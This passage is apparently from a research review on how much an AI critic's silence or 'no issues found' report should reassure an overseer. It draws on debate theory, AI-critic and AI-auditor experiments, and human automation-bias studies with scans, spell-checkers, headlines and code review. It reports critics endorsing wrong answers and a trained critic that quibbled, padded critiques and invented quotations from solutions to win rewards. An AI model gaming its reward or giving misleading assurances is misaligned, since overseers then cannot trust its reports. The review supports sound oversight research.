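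In the protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random to examine. The guarantee holds for each question individually, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does.

The example also shows why a critic's silence is stronger evidence when the argument is stable. Suppose the claim has a 30% chance of being false, and Bob checks ten of the supporting papers at random and always judges them correctly. If Alice cited 66 papers and a false claim would mean at least 17 were bad, Bob has at most about a 4% chance of missing them all. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that the claim is false to under 2%. If she cited 50 papers and a false claim would mean only one was bad, he has an 80% chance of missing it, and finding nothing lowers the chance that the claim is false only to 26%.

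Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on fragile arguments. Both protocols therefore reject some true claims whose only available arguments are fragile, so Alice's defeat isn't good evidence that her claim is false. Proofs tend to be fragile in this sense, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. The eight-model experiment covered only mathematics, where this defence against obfuscation helps least.

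### Critics that endorsed wrong answers

These theorems describe ideal players, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested how existing models behave as critics. A model proposed an answer, the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were programming problems with hidden tests and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, so the experimenters knew which answers were right. The critic was free to agree, and its agreement counts here as a null critique.

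| Critic and task | Wrong answers endorsed | Right answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of endorsement | Chance that an endorsed answer is wrong, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 22% | 1% | 0.23 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 27% | 5% | 0.29 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 37% | 16% | 0.45 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 51% | 3% | 0.53 | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programs | 53% | 4% | 0.56 | 19% |

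All five critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. The puzzle figures are the least certain. Opus reviewed only 47 wrong answers, so its 51% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

In a pilot on mathematics, a critic endorsed 300 as the answer to a problem about sharing candies among 25 students, but the official answer is different. The critic's output described the derivation as logically sound and the arithmetic as verified. Elasky and colleagues think the critic checked the final number but not the solution's interpretation of the problem.

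Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when there was a critic. In a reviewed sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

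In one of its mistakes, that judge accepted a program after a critic pointed out that it gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special case for zero, which it didn't. If a verifier made the same mistake under critique-resilient correctness, the program would count as correct even though a critic had given a valid witness to the bug.

### Rewards for objecting and rewards for agreeing

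Training can change how often a critic stays silent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model both to solve contest-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the critic's reward was the share of those judgments that went against the solution. A critic that accepted a correct solution would therefore usually receive almost no reward.

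Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out skipped steps, some of them real, and to quibble about the wording of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations from the solution. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but such a short critique may leave out a subtle flaw or explain it badly.

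This training still produced a better solver. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained with the judge alone, and didn't decline as training continued. An adversarial critic can therefore be useful in training even if it would rarely report no flaws to an overseer.

These invented figures show how a critic's rewards affect what we can infer from its silence. Of 1,000 answers, 300 are flawed. The critic suspects a flaw in 210 of the flawed answers and in 70 of the 700 sound ones. In the second row, a reward for objecting leads it to also object to 90% of the answers it doesn't suspect. In the third row, a reward for agreeing leads it to stay silent about 80% of the answers it suspects.

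| Critic's behaviour | Flawed answers accepted | Sound answers accepted | Chance of a flaw after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it suspects | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| Also objects to most other answers | 9 | 63 | 12.5% |
| Hides most of its suspicions | 258 | 686 | 27% |

Rewarding a critic for objecting makes its silence rare, but that silence is still just as strong evidence that an answer is sound, as with any critic that raises groundless objections at the same rate against flawed and sound work. The overseer, however, has 928 objections to sort through, 637 of them to sound answers. A critic that learns which answers a judge is easily persuaded to reject may not object so evenly, and the overseer would have to measure again how strong the evidence from its silence is. Rewarding a critic for agreeing makes its silence common and nearly useless as evidence.

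Even a reward for correct verdicts can favour agreement. If a critic earns one point for each correct verdict, it does best by accepting any answer to which it assigns less than a 50% chance of being wrong, so its acceptance may hide considerable doubt. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, 74% of the answers Qwen3.5-122B reviewed were right, so a critic that accepted everything would have been correct 74% of the time. Asking a critic for a probability, or penalising it more for a missed flaw than for a false alarm, would reveal more of this doubt.

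Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the known answers to the problems. A critic rewarded for judging solutions correctly became accurate. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge resisted changing its verdict or was inconsistent. Both kinds of training require known answers, which are unavailable in the work that critique-resilient correctness is meant for.

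## People shown no warning: scans, spelling and headlines

When an AI critic reports no flaws, an overseer still has to decide how carefully to search the work and how much to trust it. Psychologists have studied both decisions with simpler aids that mark some problems and leave others unmarked, such as boxes on medical scans, underlining in a word processor and warning labels on news stories.

If an aid leaves an item unmarked, a person may search it less and never see the problem. Or they may search as carefully as before, see the problem, and decide it must be harmless because the aid didn't mark it. Extra time would help in the first case but not the second. Most of the experiments count only missed problems, so distinguishing the two cases requires further evidence, such as how long people looked or how accurate they thought an item was.

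### Mammograms with and without marks

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, trained people who weren't radiologists to find a cancerous mass in mammograms (breast X-rays). The researchers pasted the mass into scans of healthy breasts. One group of 24 searched without help. For another 24, the researchers added red boxes to some scans to imitate the software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists.

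In the main test with boxes, 100 of the 5,000 scans contained a cancer. A box surrounded the cancer in 60 of them, a box was in the wrong place in 20, and the other 20 had no box. Participants knew that boxes could be wrong or missing.

| | Cancers missed when 2% of scans had one | Cancers missed when 50% of scans had one |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (separate experiment) | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
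| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No box | 25.8% | 1.7% |

When cancers were rare, participants with the aid missed 25.8% of the cancers it left unmarked, while participants who never had it missed 10.2% of all cancers. Across all 100 cancers, participants with the aid missed about 11.5%, so the aid gave no overall benefit.

The aid left 20% of cancers without a box. If people had missed 10.2% of those, about 2% of all cancers would have escaped both the aid and the person. About 5% did, so the two didn't act as independent searches.

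Boredom may explain part of the difference, because the group with the aid searched five times as many scans. Participants may also have put less effort into scans without a box, which can be sensible when time is short. Most healthy scans had no box, so a scan without one had only about a 0.5% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 2% for scans in general. The table's first row shows that people miss far more cancers when cancers are rare, and they were even rarer among unmarked scans. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn how many cancers they missed by putting in less effort.

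The timings suggest the group with the aid did search less. They took an average of 0.67 seconds to dismiss a healthy scan with no box and 0.75 seconds to dismiss one with a box. The group without the aid took 0.93 seconds. Practice could also have made the group with the aid faster.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites more direct evidence from an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues. When people knew that an aid would mark the image after their first look, they looked at less of it than when they had no aid.

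Another experiment by Kunar and colleagues suggests a change in belief. Participants looked for several kinds of mass and said whether each one they found was cancerous or harmless. Of the cancers they found, they correctly identified 74% in scans with no box, but only 60% in scans with a box somewhere else. They had already found these masses, so a shorter search can't easily explain the errors. They may have assumed that the aid would have marked a cancer. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, say this result has appeared in some of their laboratory's experiments but not all.

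Participants with the aid didn't always miss more cancers on unmarked scans, either. When they searched for several kinds of mass and cancers were rare, they missed 16.3% of unmarked cancers, against 20.0% for a group without the aid. But they also reported a mass in 32.2% of unmarked healthy scans, against 13.1% for the other group. People who report masses that readily will miss fewer cancers, which could hide any harm from the missing boxes. When half the scans contained a mass, participants with the aid missed more unmarked cancers than those without it, 13.5% against 8.5%.

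### Radiologists given a false "Normal"

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether trained readers are less easily influenced. They studied six radiologists but excluded one who saw through the cover story. Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, months apart on average, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

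The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray came with a label, "Normal" or "Abnormal", that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They labeled four patients with cancer "Normal" and eight without cancer "Abnormal".

| Session | Cancers missed when the label wrongly said "Normal" | Needless follow-ups when the label wrongly said "Abnormal" |
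|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first row gives the error rates for the same X-rays before the radiologists had any labels. They could nearly always recognise the four cancers, but missed about a third of them when the label was "Normal" and they believed it would stay on file. Each percentage in the middle column comes from only 20 readings, so its exact size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%.

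The "Normal" label did deserve some weight. It appeared on 41 X-rays, four of which showed cancer, so it lowered the chance of cancer from 50% to about 10%. A radiologist who would have put the chance at 80% from the image alone should have lowered it to about 30% after seeing the label. Most doctors would still want a follow-up scan at 30%. If the radiologists had been that sure about the four cancers, many of their changed decisions were over-reliance, but the experiment didn't record how likely they thought cancer was.

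The study didn't measure searching either. The radiologists rated their confidence in each decision, and the labels barely changed those ratings. Their beliefs may still have changed, because a radiologist can switch from thinking a patient needs a scan to thinking the patient is healthy and be equally confident both times.

Radiologists may also agree with an AI result to avoid leaving a record of disagreement. They saw the same images and labels in two sessions, but believed the AI results would be kept on file in only one of them. When they expected no record, needless follow-ups fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that difference could easily be chance. They still missed about ten times as many of these cancers as they had without AI. The experiment had no legal consequences, so a permanent record might have a larger effect in a hospital.

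The boxes also seemed to help, although they appeared only on X-rays labelled "Abnormal" and so never on the four missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the marked X-rays, which left them more effort for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times.

Two earlier studies also found that trained readers miss more of the abnormalities that an aid leaves unmarked. In a mammogram experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, readers with an aid identified 21% of the cancers it had missed, while a separate group without the aid identified 46%. Kunar and Watson cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas. Kunar and Watson also cite work by Hupse and colleagues suggesting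 that experienced radiologists rely less on the aid's marks.

### Saying nothing or saying "Cancer Absent"

An aid that finds nothing can leave the scan without a box, which counts as silence, or label it "Normal", which is an explicit all-clear. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared the two using 152 people who weren't radiologists. Participants searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid displayed a message beside the scan for 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy scans. The remaining scans had no message for some participants and a message such as "Cancer Absent" for others.

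An all-clear message was no more reliable than no message, because the aid made the same mistakes in both versions. Either result meant the chance of cancer was about 5%, down from 10%. Yet participants missed more cancers overall when every scan carried a message, and the gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider.

One odd result weakens this comparison. Participants who saw "Cancer Likely" on some scans and nothing on the rest missed flagged cancers more often than unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain this, and it accounts for part of the difference between the versions. They also had no group without an aid, so the experiment doesn't show whether silence itself made people miss more. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think a critic's "no issues found" could reassure an overseer more than a lack of comments would, even when the two are equally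 strong evidence.

### Words that the spell-checker didn't underline

A proofreader can check every word without a computer, so it is easy to see what people lose by relying on a spelling and grammar checker. Dennis Galletta and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh had 33 undergraduates proofread a business letter in Microsoft Word, about half of them with the checker on. According to CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* and The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003), students with high verbal scores on a college entrance test averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it. Students with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it.

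These totals combine two different mistakes. One passage in the letter read "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." The checker did not flag "rolls", which should have been "roles", but wrongly suggested changing "has" to "have" because it treated the name Bales as a plural. Students who left "rolls" alone missed an unmarked error, while those who wrote "Bales have" followed a bad suggestion. The second mistake is not evidence of how people treat silence.

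The researchers later expanded the experiment to 65 students and counted the two kinds of mistake separately. The letter contained five errors that the checker marked, five that it didn't, and five correct passages that it marked as errors. With the checker on, both strong and weaker writers corrected more of the marked errors, and the weaker writers improved more. Both groups also wrongly changed more of the correct passages. Strong writers left about twice as many unmarked errors uncorrected with the checker as without it, and caught no more of them than weaker writers did.

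Five items of each kind make only 15, so the early averages of 16 and 17 must come from a different count. The rise from 5 to 16 is therefore weak evidence of how many unmarked errors the strong writers overlooked, and the doubling in the larger experiment is better evidence.

The experiment measured only the errors left in the letter, so it doesn't show whether a student skimmed the line containing "rolls" or read the word, hesitated, and let it stand because it had no underline. The students expected credit for doing well, so they had a reason to try.

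The loss among strong writers is the most worrying result for an overseer, because people who are good at finding errors on their own may not be as good at finding them in work that an aid has already marked.

### Headlines without a warning label

The news experiments give the clearest evidence of increased belief, because participants weren't searching for anything. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began putting warnings on stories that fact-checkers disputed. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such warnings make people trust stories without them.

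In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, and others saw a warning on six of the false headlines. Compared with no warnings, the warnings made people rate those six as somewhat less accurate. They also made people rate the unmarked headlines, including the false ones, as somewhat more accurate, an increase called the implied truth effect.

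A second study asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each story. MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* reports the results for false stories.

| Labels that participants saw | Would share false stories labelled "FALSE" | Would share unlabelled false stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on some false stories | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" on some false stories and "TRUE" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

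Adding warnings alone raised willingness to share the unlabelled false stories from 29.8% to 36.2%. If the sharing rates for labelled and unlabelled stories stayed the same whatever the number of warnings, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false stories only if fact-checkers labelled more than about 32% of them. Below that, the extra sharing of unlabelled stories would outweigh the reduced sharing of labelled ones. But readers might trust unlabelled stories less if they knew that warnings were rare.

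The first study also asked about sharing, but the effects were tiny and not statistically significant. Pennycook and colleagues attribute this to asking participants about accuracy just before asking about sharing. That is plausible, but the evidence for an effect on sharing still comes from the second study, which was much smaller than the one showing the effect on belief.

### When trusting an unlabelled story is reasonable

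Pennycook and colleagues also built a Bayesian model of the reader. A missing warning can mean that fact-checkers examined the story and found it true, or that nobody examined it. The reader has a starting belief about the story, an estimate k of the chance that fact-checkers examined it, and an estimate e of the chance that they misjudge a story they examine.

A false story has no warning if nobody checked it or if the checkers wrongly passed it, which has probability 1 − k(1 − e). A true story has no warning unless the checkers wrongly condemned it, which gives 1 − ke. The likelihood ratio of a missing warning is therefore

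[1 − k(1 − e)] / [1 − ke]

This is below 1 whenever fact-checkers examine some stories and are right more often than wrong. So a reader who reasons correctly should trust unlabelled stories at least slightly more than if there were no warnings.

How much a missing warning should raise a reader's trust in a story depends mainly on k, the share of stories that fact-checkers examine. Take a story with a 50% chance of being false and fact-checkers who are wrong 5% of the time. If they examine 80% of stories, a missing warning lowers the chance that the story is false to 20%. If they examine 10%, the chance is still about 48%. A reader who assumes that 80% of stories are examined when only 10% are will trust unlabelled stories far too much, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

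In the first study, a modest increase in trust in headlines without a warning was justified. Half of the 24 headlines were false, but only six of the 18 without a warning were, so a missing warning lowered the chance that a headline was false from 50% to 33%. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "perfectly rational". The added trust is therefore not over-reliance in itself, but false stories that nobody has checked gain it too.

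Labelling verified stories removes the ambiguity of a missing label. If checkers label every story they examine and are equally likely to examine true and false ones, a missing label shows only that nobody checked the story. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the model predicts no implied truth effect. Many participants who saw only warnings said they thought the unlabelled stories had passed a check. Far fewer said so when some stories carried a "TRUE" label.

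Willingness to share unlabelled false stories was 26.9%, slightly lower than the 29.8% when no stories had labels. One possible reason is that participants expected checkers to confirm true stories more often than they caught false ones. If half of all stories are false, and checkers label 60% of true stories and 40% of false ones, an unlabelled story has a 60% chance of being false.

The "TRUE" labels helped, while the "Cancer Absent" messages seemed to do harm, because the two conveyed different information. The "TRUE" labels distinguished verified stories from unchecked ones. "Cancer Absent" appeared on every scan that the aid didn't flag, so it added no information beyond the absence of a flag. A critic's report could work like the "TRUE" labels if it accurately listed the passages the critic had examined.

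### Warnings that the aid is fallible

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson tried this in three mammogram experiments, each with 40 people who weren't radiologists. In each, half the participants read about the aid's benefits and half about its drawbacks.

In the first experiment, participants read a mild warning that the boxes were likely to cause people to miss a cancer "if it is incorrectly used". The warning made no difference to missed cancers or false alarms. The second experiment used a much stronger warning, which said that the boxes are often incorrect and that people can rely on them and not search properly. Participants who read it were told to ignore the boxes. The other group read that the boxes were accurate and was told to use them.

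The strong warning reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place, though the statistical evidence for this was weak, and it didn't increase misses when the box was right. It didn't significantly reduce misses when a cancer had no box, which is the case most like a critic's silence.

Half of the scans in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson repeated it with cancers in only 10% of scans, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses of any kind. Real screening finds cancer in under 1% of patients, so the warning may do little there to prevent missed cancers. Kunar and Watson also had no neutral group, so some of the differences may come from the praise the other participants read. Neither warning included the number of cancers the aid left unmarked, which participants would need to know to decide how carefully to search an unmarked scan.

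### Looking before seeing the marks

An overseer could also search the work before reading the aid's report. Kunar tested this with 20 people who weren't radiologists, and 10% of the scans they saw contained a cancer. In one session, the boxes appeared with the scan. In the other, participants gave an answer without boxes, then saw the scan again with any boxes and gave a final answer.

Looking first lowered the share of missed cancers from 29% to 21%, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement came from scans with the box in the wrong place. The difference wasn't statistically significant for cancers with no box. Misses rose from 6% to 11% for correctly marked cancers, perhaps because participants were reluctant to change their first answer.

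Some of the improvement may not reflect better searching. Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who missed the cancer, saw a box in the wrong place and changed their answer to "present" would have counted as correct. Participants spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, so Kunar doubts that they searched thoroughly again and thinks they probably trusted the box. A better test would ask people to mark the cancer's location, just as stricter tests of AI critics require the critic to name the right error.

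The improvement doesn't contradict the eye-tracking result that people search less on a first look when they expect help later. Du-Crow and colleagues compared that first look with a search that had no aid at any stage, while Kunar compared it with a search with the boxes shown from the start. An unaided first look may be better than starting with the boxes and still be worse than a search by someone who expects no help.

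Making the aid optional worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, participants could ask to see the boxes after their first answer, but did so for only 34% of scans. They raised fewer false alarms than when the boxes appeared automatically (17% against 30%), but missed more cancers (32% against 26%).

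## Code reviewers and AI auditors given a reassuring report

Boxes on scans and warnings on headlines are much simpler than an AI critic's report, which uses full sentences to describe flaws and may add assurances about the rest of the work. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how professional programmers respond to such reports.

### Three versions of the same review

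The researchers recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience and planted 48 issues in 12 short programs. Most were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were bugs.

Developers did some reviews without a report and others starting from a report by GPT-4. In a third condition, the researchers wrote a report that listed every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it. Developers could keep, edit or delete a report's comments and add their own. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

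| | No report | GPT-4's report | Complete report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the report supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points. This made their reviews longer, but they found no more of the planted issues, which two outside developers rated as more serious than GPT-4's additional points. Reviews with a report also took more time on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

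GPT-4's reports contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found 50%. If developers given the reports had found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, their final reviews would have contained about 71%, but they contained hardly more than GPT-4 had supplied. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the reports discouraged developers from searching elsewhere. But GPT-4 may also have found mostly the issues that any developer would have found. If all of its 42% were among the 50% that developers find alone, the total would be 50% even with developers searching as hard as they would alone.

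The positions of the comments support the first explanation. Unaided developers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those given GPT-4's report commented on 371, although individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions. Developers who had the same report tended to comment on the same places. An overseer who collects several reviews therefore gains less from each extra reviewer if they all started from the same AI report.

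But a comment's position doesn't show what a developer read. Someone who read an unmarked passage and judged it sound left the same record as someone who skipped it, so the experiment can't show whether developers searched less or became more confident that the code was sound. The experiment was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's report on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost zero, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to double.

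One of GPT-4's reports named no issues in a program that had four planted issues. Each program averaged two reviews per condition, so too few developers saw this report to show how people respond to one that names no issues.

### Did the reports make developers overconfident?

GPT-4's report did not measurably raise developers' confidence in their finished reviews. The estimated increase, adjusted for experience and program, was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.5. Developers also found the same share of planted issues with the report as without it, so there is no sign that it made them more confident relative to their performance.

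That counts against the claim that AI review generally makes people surer of their work. It is weaker evidence about silence, because the rating barely changed with how complete a review was. Developers with the complete report usually listed every planted issue but were only 0.3 points more confident than developers who had found half. The rating also covered the whole review, so a developer could have become too sure of the unmarked code without giving a higher number. The radiologists who missed more cancers after a false "Normal" label also reported about the same confidence as before.

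Later research on developers has mostly measured other things. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists as future work controlled studies of reviewers' automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers were often worried that over-reliance on AI leads to shallower reviews, but this figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

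An eye-tracking experiment shows why developers' own accounts of how they review code are poor evidence. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners review human-written code with some passages falsely labelled as AI-generated. Many participants said they read those passages more thoroughly. They did look at them for longer, by up to 60% for one complex passage, but their eyes didn't move in the shorter jumps expected in closer reading. The researchers didn't count the faults that participants found. Eye tracking could also show whether developers skip passages that a critic has left unmarked.

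Scrutiny may also fade as people gain experience with AI work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while approval of human-written code in the same projects declined. The reviewers may have grown careless, or they may have learned which changes needed little checking. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the bugs they let through.

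### AI auditors that accepted false assurances

In many pipelines, the overseer is an AI model that reads another tool's report before judging the work. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether such models check reassuring claims as closely as alarming ones. They used 916 pairs of functions (small units of a program) from real software, each pair containing a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations judged functions as vulnerable or safe in a total of 16,572 audits.

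In most conditions, the function came with notes like those of a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Some notes gave a false assurance, describing a safety check that a flawed function didn't have. Others raised a false alarm by reporting that a repaired function lacked a check it did have. The function's code was enough to refute either claim. Liu and Gao compared each model's verdicts under false notes with its verdicts under true notes about the same operations.

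A DeepSeek model detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Four of seven models tested later showed significant drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

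The model's written answers fit this account. It disputed the notes in 80% of its answers about false alarms but in only 28% of those about false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it, in a separate request, to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could refute most false assurances but usually hadn't tried. Ability may still explain part of the gap, since showing that a check is absent requires examining every place it could be. The model refuted every false claim for 48 of the 57 repaired functions but for only 36 of the 57 flawed ones.

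The 11-point drop combines the loss of a correct warning with the effect of a false claim, because the true notes on a flawed function included a warning about the real problem, which the false version replaced with an assurance. On a larger set of functions, relevant true notes had raised this model's detection of flaws by about six points compared with no notes, though that gain wasn't statistically significant. So the experiment shows that a false assurance is worse than a true warning, but not that it is worse than no notes.

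The drop gives an overseer less reason to trust the auditor's own "safe" verdict. Suppose a function has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the tool's notes on sound functions are true. If the DeepSeek model then judges the function "safe", the chance of a flaw is about 14% if the tool's notes on flawed functions are also true, and about 19% if they are false assurances.

### Measuring the asymmetry

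Accuracy is a poor measure of how far a model defers to its notes. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to move further that way after a false alarm, and a false assurance may not be enough to change its verdict. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(judged safe | false assurance) − P(judged safe | true notes), on flawed functions

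alarm shift = P(judged vulnerable | false alarm) − P(judged vulnerable | true notes), on repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For the DeepSeek model, the assurance shift was about +0.11 and the alarm shift about −0.12, which gives an asymmetry of 0.23. If the model had followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would have been zero.

Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before running seven new models. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven. They registered the plan only internally, so outsiders cannot confirm its date.

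The seven models judged the functions that Liu and Gao had already used, so this replication covers new models but not new code. On new functions, the DeepSeek model's drop was six points and could have been chance, while a Qwen model that had seemed unaffected dropped 11 points. A model that resists false assurances in one test may therefore not resist them in another.

### When the record is merely silent

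An incomplete record can mislead an AI judge without containing a false statement. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards. Some answers wrongly cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and in some conditions also a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half of the replacements from that record. The table shows how many errors the judges caught among the 24 whose replacements had been deleted.

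| Judge | No record | Record lists the old standard as "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors when given the line "No replacement recorded" than when given no record at all, even though the line was true. The judges gave the incomplete record far too much weight. They had reason to give it some, because with a complete record they caught nearly every error and raised fewer false alarms.

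Using only the texts, Gemini flagged 43 of 48 standards that had been replaced and six of 48 that a newer document had merely updated. A flag from Gemini multiplied the odds of replacement by about seven. Since the record omitted half of the replacements, the lack of a recorded replacement should only have halved those odds. If the two kinds of standard were equally common, a flagged standard with no recorded replacement would still have had about a 78% chance of having been replaced, which is high enough to report.

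Gemini had detected many of the conflicts. When Shah and colleagues added a reply option for disagreement between the record and the texts, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors. The other judges rarely did. Some of Gemini's silences therefore occurred because the original form had no suitable option.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

A reassuring report can also be a number. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave a Claude model financial briefs to review, each with nine figures and at most one planted error. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and an error that reached the client as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%.

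In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the reviewer looked up figures in every draft and no errors remained. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. In a third version, Lijo gave the same false rate but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. Errors still remained in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

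The two versions with the false rate let through 16 errors, all in reviews that had not looked at a line that would have exposed the error. Every review that did look at such a line corrected the figure. The false rate thus made the reviewer search less, but had no visible effect on how it judged what it found. The reviewer was right to skip the check given a 3% rate and the stated costs, so the fault lay in the rate it was told.

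Lijo also gives a formula for how long an ideal reviewer should search. Let q be the chance of a flaw, κ the average time needed to find a flaw that is present, c the cost of missing it and R the cost of repairing it, all in minutes. If the chance of still not having found the flaw falls exponentially with time, the best search time is

κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

and no search is worthwhile when q is below q†. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, q† is about 0.85%. At a 30% chance of a flaw, the reviewer should search for about 18 minutes.

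By the same formula, if a critic's silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 12%, an overseer's best search time falls from about 18 minutes to 13. An overseer who mistakenly thinks the chance is now 3% will stop after about six minutes, and the share of works with an undetected flaw will be 3.4% instead of 0.85%.

Lijo's AI reviewer didn't adjust its effort this smoothly. When it knew the true rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews. The experiment tested one model whose instructions stated the costs explicitly, and Lijo notes that it isn't direct evidence about people.

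### Telling the overseer to be careful

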